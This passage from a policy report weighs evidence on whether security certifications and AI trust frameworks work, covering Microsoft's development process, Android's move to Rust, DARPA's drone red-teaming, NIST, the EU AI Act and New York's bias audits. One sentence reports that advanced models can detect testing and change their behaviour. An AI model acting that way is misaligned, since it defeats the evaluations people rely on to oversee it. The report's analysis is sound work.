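There is even less evidence on ISO 27001. In DSIT's surveys, 26% of Cyber Essentials users also used ISO 27001, as did 11% of organisations that had never had Cyber Essentials. Of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five technical controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that buyers can't assume a certificate for managing security guarantees the basics. DSIT did not compare breaches at these organisations with breaches elsewhere. The longitudinal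 survey's result for organisations with at least one standard doesn't isolate ISO 27001, and in its fifth wave the UK government advised readers to use a different survey as the main source on how common incidents are. These surveys therefore don't show whether ISO 27001 reduces breaches.

### Testing a large effect

If Cyber Essentials prevented 92% of losses, a trial of practical size could show it. By the sample-size formula for comparing two incident rates, the trial would need about 94 organisations per group if one in ten uncertified organisations had an incident each year. At the much lower rate of insurance claims that At-Bay reported, it would need about 8,300 per group, still well below the number of organisations certified each year.

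The government has already had an opportunity to run such a trial. IASME reports that a public programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations obtain Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If more had applied than the programme could fund, the government could have chosen among them at random, as a trial requires.

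## Programmes that removed whole classes of defect

Certifiers assess whether a product has a general property such as security. Microsoft, Google and the US military's research agency each targeted specific kinds of programming error that attackers relied on, and changed how programmers worked so that those errors became rare or impossible.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Bill Gates announced Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative in an email to staff in early 2002. Microsoft began with a broad list of four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) called the initiative a "public relations mea culpa".

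But the company had also changed its code. According to Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, it halted development of its next server system and two other Windows releases for 10 to 12 weeks while developers searched the source code for flaws. It later turned this emergency effort into a permanent process, which Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe. Lipner is the Orange Book's historian and critic, and both men helped run the new process. Its main steps were:

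- Threat modelling: for each component, the team lists what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it, and what would stop them.
- Coding standards: programmers replace error-prone ways of copying text and filling memory with safer ones.
- Mandatory tools: some scan the source code for known kinds of error, and others, called fuzzers, feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails.
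- Code review: trained developers read the code for errors that the tools miss.
- Final Security Review: a central team, independent of the developers, examines the product, which cannot be released without this review.

In 2004 Microsoft published counts of its security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws. The Windows figures cover only bulletins rated "critical" or "important".

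| Comparison | Period for each count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months | 7 | 1 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the Windows result. If bulletins arrived independently and at the same underlying rate, a split as uneven as 7 and 1 would occur about 7% of the time, but one as uneven as 40 and 9 almost never would. The SQL Server and Exchange figures are also weaker because they compare the same product before and after a service pack. Outsiders had already found many of the easier flaws by the time the service packs came out, so some decline was likely anyway.

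Critics also objected that Microsoft had no "important" rating when it released Windows 2000. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. That removes the inconsistency if Microsoft rated its own products impartially.

### Who was looking for flaws

Bulletin counts depend on how many people are looking for flaws, and few customers had Windows Server 2003 in its first year. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the improved server systems would take several years to reach even half of those in use. Attackers and researchers may have concentrated on the older systems, where a flaw would affect more machines. But flaw-hunting was a growing business, which would have pushed the later count up.

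Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August as researchers used AI to find them. Microsoft repaired a record 1,413 flaws in October, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. The rise in disclosures probably reflects the change in searching, since software is very unlikely to have become twice as flawed in seven months. The number of flaws that attackers used is a better measure of danger, and it rose too, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026).

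One kind of evidence from Microsoft is less affected by this problem. When outsiders reported an attack on an old version of Windows, its staff checked whether the attack would also work on versions still in development. Lipner and Howard write that in a growing number of cases, security changes already made or planned for the new version blocked it. This comparison is fairer because it tests the same attack on both versions, but they give no figures.

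Some of the improvement came from switching features off. Howard (2003), in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, explains that one of the first steps was turning off less commonly used services, since a flaw in a service that isn't running is much harder to exploit. The new version of Microsoft's web server had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was not installed by default. The number of errors in the code therefore may not have fallen as much as the number of serious bulletins. Customers still benefited, because Microsoft shipped the stripped-down configuration to everyone instead of only submitting it to a laboratory.

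Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims but went on to conclude that the process was effective. The counts make a real improvement likely, but they don't show how large it was or which steps produced it. Microsoft's security team thought threat modelling mattered most, but this was only their opinion.

### Memory errors and how a language prevents them

Programmers write much low-level software in C and C++, which leave them to keep track of memory themselves. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and an attacker sends 80. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. By choosing those bytes, the attacker can take over the program. In another common error, a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, although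 something else now occupies it.

A memory-safe language does this check itself. It compares the 80 bytes with the space available and stops the program before it overwrites anything. To prevent the second error, Java keeps a block of memory for as long as anything refers to it. The compiler for Rust, a newer language for low-level work, rejects a program if a reference could outlast the data it points to. Programmers can mark parts of Rust code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware.

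Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. This worked surprisingly fast because flaws are concentrated in new code. Google (2024) models the proportion of flaws remaining after t years as e^(−t/λ), where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). If programmers stop adding memory errors, the total falls as people find and repair the existing ones.

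### Android's share and Android's count

The 2019 and 2022 counts come from Google (2022), the 2024 figures from Google's later post, and the 2025 share from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming Google counted the same way each time.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws | Other flaws (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
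| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 114 |
| 2025 | – | under 20% | – |

A falling share of memory-safety flaws could be misleading without the counts. If Android had 76 memory-safety flaws and 24 others one year, then 76 and 241 some years later, the share would drop from 76% to 24% even though the number of memory-safety flaws stayed the same. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when the share fell but the number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly.

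The count fell steeply over the whole period, so the improvement is real. But other flaws roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, offsetting more than half of the decline. Researchers who found fewer memory errors may have started looking for other kinds, or the growing amount of Java code may have contained more logic errors. Users still benefited overall, because memory errors were more dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's flaws but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that attackers could exploit remotely. Over several years they accounted for 78% of the flaws that attackers were known to have used.

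The 2025 share comes without a count, and by 2026 guessing one would be risky. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). If a fifth of those were memory errors, that month's total of more than 40 would exceed Google's projection for all of 2024, even though the share had fallen.

Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not prove causation. Over the same years, it had also added fuzzing and a hardened memory allocator, the component that hands out blocks of memory. It argued that other projects had adopted such tools without a comparable shift in the kinds of flaw they had.

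The difference between languages supports this answer. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust estimate rests on one flaw in about five million lines, which the team caught before release, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million. That would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The gap may narrow because researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, but it would have to narrow enormously to disappear.

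### A drone built to resist attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted mathematical proof that certain errors were absent. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) concentrated on vehicles. To explain why, *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers broke into a car using a song that played normally on a PC but overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player, which let them run their own code.

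DARPA hired a red team, professional attackers who test a system for its owner, and gave them six weeks with each vehicle and all its source code. They could take over the original quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator. The builders then rewrote much of its software in a language that produces only memory-safe code, and proved that:

- the software is memory safe
- the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials
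- any valid message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect

The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in. For the next test, the builders added an unverified camera application running on Linux. They isolated it with seL4, a small operating system core with its own proof of correctness, and gave the red team full control of the Linux side. A mid-flight attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. The team also could not disrupt a Boeing helicopter protected in the same way.

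This is stronger evidence than a certificate usually provides, because skilled people with inside knowledge attacked the same vehicle before and after the change. But it comes from one red team with limited time, and two of the three authors worked at DARPA.

The proofs held only if the hardware worked correctly and attackers had no physical access. They did not prevent radio jamming, since the guarantee about valid messages covered only messages that arrived. Other gaps came from the specifications, the precise statements of what the software should do. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), found an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also remaining vulnerabilities. An aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because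 its designers had modelled its braking badly. DARPA had excluded many aspects of communications security from the start, and some engineers misused the tools and believed they had guarantees they lacked.

Tests of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, show the same difference between proved and unproved parts more precisely. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr's team ran random tests on several C compilers and found 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, but those were in a part that the proof did not then cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. The team found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, although it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested.

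The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. That work produced a proof of the code itself, whereas the Orange Book's top class required verification only of the design.

### What certifiers cannot do

Android's team could count the defects it was trying to remove, so the yearly figures would have shown if the new languages had made no difference. Nobody can count confidentiality in the same way, so certifiers tend to count certificates. A countable target can also draw attention away from everything else, as happened with the State Department's scoring programme. The remaining HACMS flaws and the rise in Android's other flaws suggest that much work is left after one kind of defect is removed.

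All three programmes were also run by people with power over the code. Microsoft's managers could stop development for weeks, whereas a testing laboratory can only refuse a certificate. Howard told eWeek, in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had made the new rules "absolutely mandatory". Only organisations that write the software have this power, so a shopkeeper buying a payment terminal still needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one.

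These programmes responded to failures by changing their processes as well as repairing the flaws. Microsoft's staff studied reported flaws and used the results to improve their scanning tools or start a review of a whole subsystem. In HACMS, the red team gave its findings to the builders at the end of each phase. After the near-miss in Rust, Android's engineers fixed a gap in their crash reports that had slowed the diagnosis, and began writing new training on unsafe code. By contrast, the US Common Criteria programme for years collected no figures on the flaws its laboratories found.

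These three features occurred together, so it is unclear from these programmes how much each one contributed. The programmes are also not a random sample, because companies and agencies have more reason to publish figures about programmes that worked. Similar efforts may have failed without being reported.

### Whether the broad list deserves the credit

A defender of lists could reply that broad principles make this detailed work possible by setting an organisation's priorities. Microsoft is the best case for this view. It had a team devoted to reducing flaws in Windows well before 2002, so it did not lack expertise. The difference in 2002 was that its leaders temporarily put security ahead of new features. Lipner and Howard say that the halt in development would have been much harder without the leaders' active support.

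However, an embarrassing security flaw in late 2001 may have made security a priority before the list did. Thurrott traces the initiative to the reaction of Jim Allchin, a Microsoft vice president, to that flaw. The list also did little for code that nobody had reworked. The night before Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft issued two new critical bulletins for systems already in use, according to MCPmag. The list had influence because the people behind it could halt the company's most important product, which no outside standards body could have done.

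Android's case doesn't depend on a list. Google says the team changed languages because memory errors were becoming more costly and complex to manage. Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) notes that the National Security Agency publicly advised using memory-safe languages about three years after that change, shortly before Google published its 2022 results.

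Lists could still spread these methods to companies that would not adopt them on their own. Fisher and colleagues hope that military agencies will require proofs of correctness when they buy software, and that suppliers will then use the same skills on products such as pacemakers. A computer can recheck a proof, so an assessor would have little room to be lenient about it. But someone would still have to judge whether the specification described the right behaviour, and a lenient assessor could approve a bad specification.

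## What AI trust frameworks list and how it is checked

Most AI frameworks take the older approach of listing general properties, such as safety, transparency and fairness, unlike the programmes at Microsoft, Google and DARPA. The frameworks differ mainly in their legal force and in who checks the systems, so the same system could face very different tests under different frameworks.

### Seven characteristics and no pass mark

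NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. One of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability, meaning that it does its intended job without failing
- safety, meaning that it does not endanger people, property or the environment
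- security and resilience, against both attacks and unexpected changes
- accountability and transparency, so that people can find out about the system and its outputs
- explainability and interpretability, so that people can understand how it works and what its output means
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including the management of harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It warns that improving the characteristics one at a time isn't enough, because they can conflict. For example, when data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect fairness. NIST sets no minimum for any characteristic and tells organisations to use human judgment to choose metrics and thresholds.

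NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, groups recommended actions under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says these actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose among them. The wording is stricter for some characteristics than for others. An organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, but for fairness it should evaluate the system and document the results. An organisation that found its system unfair and documented this would satisfy that item, although NIST expects it to use the results when managing risks.

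NIST describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for every sector, so the lack of a pass mark is deliberate. A threshold that suited a hospital would probably make little sense for a film recommendation service. But a buyer learns little from a vendor's claim to follow the framework, because the vendor may have adopted every action or only a few, and may have set its own thresholds very low.

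NIST is also revising the framework, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version includes actions on the diversity of teams and the environmental impact of training models. Herley argued that no observation can show that a security requirement is unnecessary, but a government can order a deletion without such evidence. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

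### From an ethics list to a law

The European list began as non-binding ethics guidance. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in 2020 it turned them into ALTAI, a voluntary questionnaire that organisations could use to assess themselves.

The EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024. According to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, the law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants' CVs or scores exams. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, lists the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

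The table matches the expert group's requirements with the closest items on the other two lists.

| Expert group, 2019 | NIST characteristics | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Risk management; accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Data quality and governance |
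| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; logging; technical documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Checks for bias, as part of data governance |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Technical documentation; quality management |

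NIST covers human oversight and environmental impact in its recommended actions rather than in its list of properties. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems narrowed or dropped the expert group's broadest social goals. Fairness became a duty to look for bias and correct it, and societal well-being has no direct equivalent. These changes made the list easier to check, but a system could now meet every requirement and still fall short of what the group intended.

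### Waiting for the standards

The Act's requirements are still too general for an assessor to test. To make them testable, the EU relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

These standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators acknowledged that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than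 a week before many of those rules were due to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, a quality management standard. It covers how a company organises its work, so it does not specify how accurate or robust a system must be.

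A separate European standard, the AI trustworthiness framework, covers those questions. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an entry point to more detailed standards, with general requirements that companies can adapt to their own field. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed three parts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight, as under development in July 2026. A fourth part covers accuracy.

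In May 2025 the German standards institute DIN listed robustness with accuracy in Part 2. Robustness now has its own Part 5, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the start of that project as 4 August 2026, two days after many of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Experts had been working on the subject before then, but if the rules had applied on the original date, companies would have had to comply without a finished European standard to follow.

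Outsiders also can't easily check the drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies. Researchers who wanted to look for gaps, as Stevens and colleagues did with three security standards, might therefore have to join a committee or wait for the final text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

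A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which include the most capable AI systems, such as large language models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers companies to a code of practice, but companies that follow the code are not presumed to comply with the Act.

### A certified company and a testing toolkit

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI through its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. It resembles ISO 27001, the security management standard. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those certifiers. The certificate does not cover any particular model, so a certified company could still sell a system that works badly.

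Singapore's AI Verify is closer to a test of the product. The government launched it in 2022 with eleven principles and a software toolkit that could run technical tests for three of them (fairness, explainability and robustness). For the rest, companies answered questions about their procedures. A company tests its own system and can show the report to customers. Singapore did not set a pass mark or promise that a tested system would be safe or free of bias.

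### Robustness under four frameworks

NIST adopts an international definition under which a robust system maintains its "level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Suppose a company that sells a CV-sorting tool tests it against the decisions of experienced recruiters. The tool agrees with them on 92% of CVs in the usual layout and 81% of the same CVs in an unusual layout. If applicants add hidden text designed to fool it, agreement drops to 55%.

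Whether this tool counts as robust depends on the threshold. If one applicant in ten uses an unusual layout and nobody cheats, overall agreement is about 91% (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 81 = 90.9). The tool would pass a rule that required 90% agreement overall but fail one that allowed a drop of no more than five points between layouts. NIST discusses inputs designed to fool a system, such as hidden text, as part of security, so an assessor who treated security and robustness separately might leave the hidden-text result, which is the worst, out of the robustness score.

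Under the NIST framework, the company should show that the tool is reliable in conditions like those its customers will use it in, and document how far the results apply elsewhere. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the tool's front-line developers. But the company decides how much risk it will tolerate, and *Manage*, part of a NIST companion guide, lets the company decide whether to deploy the tool, so it could accept 81%, record the reason and release the tool.

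The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance and declares that the tool conforms. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need it. Once the rules apply, it will be illegal to sell a tool that doesn't meet the requirements, and national authorities will be able to order its withdrawal. The Act is the only one of the four frameworks that could keep the CV tool off the market. But until the robustness standard is ready, the company and the authorities could reasonably disagree about whether 81% is enough.

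An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the company had set objectives for its AI systems, assessed the risks and carried out the tests it had planned. The auditor might refuse a certificate to a company with no testing process, but would probably pass one that had carefully tested the tool, recorded the 81% and accepted it. With AI Verify, the company would report how the tool's performance changed when the inputs changed, and customers would have to judge the result.

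| Framework | Evidence about robustness | Who checks | What counts as failing | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Tests in realistic conditions; documented limits | The organisation, possibly with independent assessors | Exceeding the organisation's own risk tolerance | Only the organisation itself |
| AI Act | Technical documentation and test results | The provider for recruitment tools; outside bodies for some other systems | Less than an "appropriate level" | Authorities can order withdrawal |
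| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of objectives, risk assessments and testing | An outside certification body | Not managing AI as the standard requires | The certifier can refuse the organisation, not the tool |
| AI Verify | Test results and answers about procedures | The company | No set threshold | None |

More detailed methods for testing robustness exist. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a path from a law to a standard, a test procedure, a tool and finally a certificate. Its examples of test procedures include an ISO/IEC method for evaluating the robustness of neural networks and an IEEE standard for image recognition services. Another draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of possible inputs.

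A statistical test is less useful against someone who is trying to cheat. If a tester randomly picks 1,000 altered CVs and the tool handles all of them correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of such CVs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That could be very reassuring for accidental variations in layout. But an applicant trying to fool the tool doesn't choose changes at random and needs only one that works.

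Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, warn that advanced models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Good test results might then not show how a model behaves for customers. The scanning companies that assessed online shops didn't have this problem, because a shop's website had no way of adjusting its answers to suit a scan.

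### Fairness needs a choice first

An assessor needs a threshold to check robustness. Checking fairness also requires choosing a definition, because a tool can satisfy one definition and fail another. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for jobs through the CV tool. Because many of the jobs require long experience, 600 of the older applicants and 300 of the younger ones are qualified. The tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

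| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| All applicants shortlisted | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 480 of 560 (86%) | 240 of 380 (63%) |

The first two rows show that the tool meets one definition of fairness, which is that equally qualified people have the same chance of being shortlisted. It fails a second, which requires both groups to be shortlisted at the same rate, and a third, which requires shortlisted applicants to be equally likely to be qualified whatever their age.

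Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, T the share of qualified people the tool shortlists, and F the share of unqualified people it shortlists. Then:

share of the group shortlisted = F + p(T − F)

share of the shortlist that is qualified = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T and F are the same for both groups but p differs, the first quantity can be equal across the groups only if T = F, meaning the tool can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. If the tool shortlists any qualified applicants, the second can be equal only if F = 0, meaning it never shortlists anyone unqualified. Even a perfect tool would shortlist 60% of the older applicants and 30% of the younger ones.

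Each definition has merits. Equal chances for qualified people seem fair to individual applicants, but only if the tool's standard for "qualified" is fair. If past discrimination kept some people from gaining experience, equal shortlisting rates might correct for it. An employer who sees only the shortlist may care most about the third definition, which requires the tool's recommendations to be equally reliable for both groups.

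The Orange Book's evaluators could eventually settle the meaning of "named object" with a ruling. A clearer definition of fairness would help too, but whoever wrote it would be deciding which applicants should be harmed by the tool's mistakes. NIST acknowledges that fairness is hard to define because perceptions of it differ between cultures and applications. It adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, which none of the figures in the table would show.

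Some standards bodies are trying to make fairness easier to check. Agarwal and Nene cite a 2023 Indian standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, with a certification process. A European standard on managing bias is still in draft. If a standard lets vendors choose the definition of fairness, they could run every test and report only the favourable results, which for the CV tool would be the first two rows. Requiring vendors to choose and explain a definition before testing would make this harder.

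Assessors also need to know which group each person belongs to. An employer can often estimate age from a CV, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use this data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, subject to the same safeguards. The change removes a practical obstacle to checking for bias, but it doesn't specify which kind of equality to look for.

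### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments in July 2026. They chose a varied set, including the AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, guidance from UNESCO, a safety benchmark from Stanford University and a set of Microsoft tools. They used public documents to score each instrument as strong, partial or none on several dimensions, which they took from the ISO/IEC vocabulary for certification and from research on auditing algorithms. They describe eight dimensions but publish scores for seven. The table counts how many instruments received each score.

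| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Coverage of the system's lifecycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Signal to the market | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Legitimacy | 1 | 7 | 2 |

No instrument scored strongly on impact, and none required evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve. The researchers point out that a product could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework without measurably benefiting anyone. However, most of the instruments were designed to manage risks, so leaving out evidence of benefits limits their scope but does not necessarily mean they fail at their purpose.

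The scores describe what the documents require or recommend. The AI Act received a strong score for assurance although its high-risk rules did not yet apply and most of the supporting standards were unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001 also received a strong score, but the assurance it provides is about an organisation. The scale makes a law, a benchmark and a company's software look more comparable than they are. The reasons for individual scores are in a separate document. The researchers did not test whether any instrument reduced harm.

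They also had a proposal to support. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for independent certification based on real-world outcomes, with several tiers that buyers can easily recognise. The only instrument that sent a strong signal to the market was the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label. But a recognisable label can mislead, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring stronger evidence for the higher tiers and independent oversight of the certifiers. Certification would still need a reliable way to measure outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that mature measures of benefit don't yet exist.

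A second review has a similar conflict of interest. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) examined thirteen frameworks for auditing AI, including NIST's and the ALTAI questionnaire. They concluded that the frameworks rely on documents and occasional reviews, which can't keep up with AI agents that act quickly and change often. They then proposed a system of continuous automated checks, which reached the level they call "posture-ready" on their own benchmark.

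Their criticism is still plausible for several of these frameworks. ALTAI is a questionnaire, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends largely on records of how a company manages its work. The criticism is less fair to NIST's framework, which recommends testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterward. But that framework is voluntary and requires no outside assessment, so a company can write a monitoring plan and never carry it out.

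## What AI trust frameworks have changed so far

Most AI frameworks are voluntary or have not yet taken full effect, so there is little record of what they have achieved. New York City's Local Law 144, which has a longer record than most, has required employers since July 2023 to hire auditors who check some automated hiring tools for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first such law in the world.

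### Bias audits in New York

An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify applicants. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the ratio for women 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

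Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 without breaking it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. It also covers only sex and race, so an auditor would not have to calculate a ratio for age. The invented CV tool that shortlisted 56% of older applicants and 38% of younger ones would have an impact ratio of 0.68 for the younger group.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

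In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

A missing audit is not necessarily a violation, so these numbers are not proof of mass evasion. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its use of a tool, and applicants can't see how it weighs the output.

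Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. Some would be violations, such as ignorance of the law or a decision to hide a bad result. But the employer may also use no such tool, or send its notices by email, neither of which would be a violation. The researchers could therefore count employers that complied but not those that broke the law, an uncertainty they call "null compliance".

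Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This change in behaviour helps applicants only if whatever replaced the tools is less biased. Human recruiters can discriminate too, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

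### What the published audits leave out

The published audits may be the favourable ones, because an employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although a percentage elsewhere in the paper implies that about 15 were. Wright and colleagues also report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

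Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding because each report contains many ratios. The earlier reports averaged about 30, so if each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would include at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5).

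A larger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most-selected group, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them belonged to the first group and were rejected, that group's selection rate would fall to 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% would have been below 0.8.

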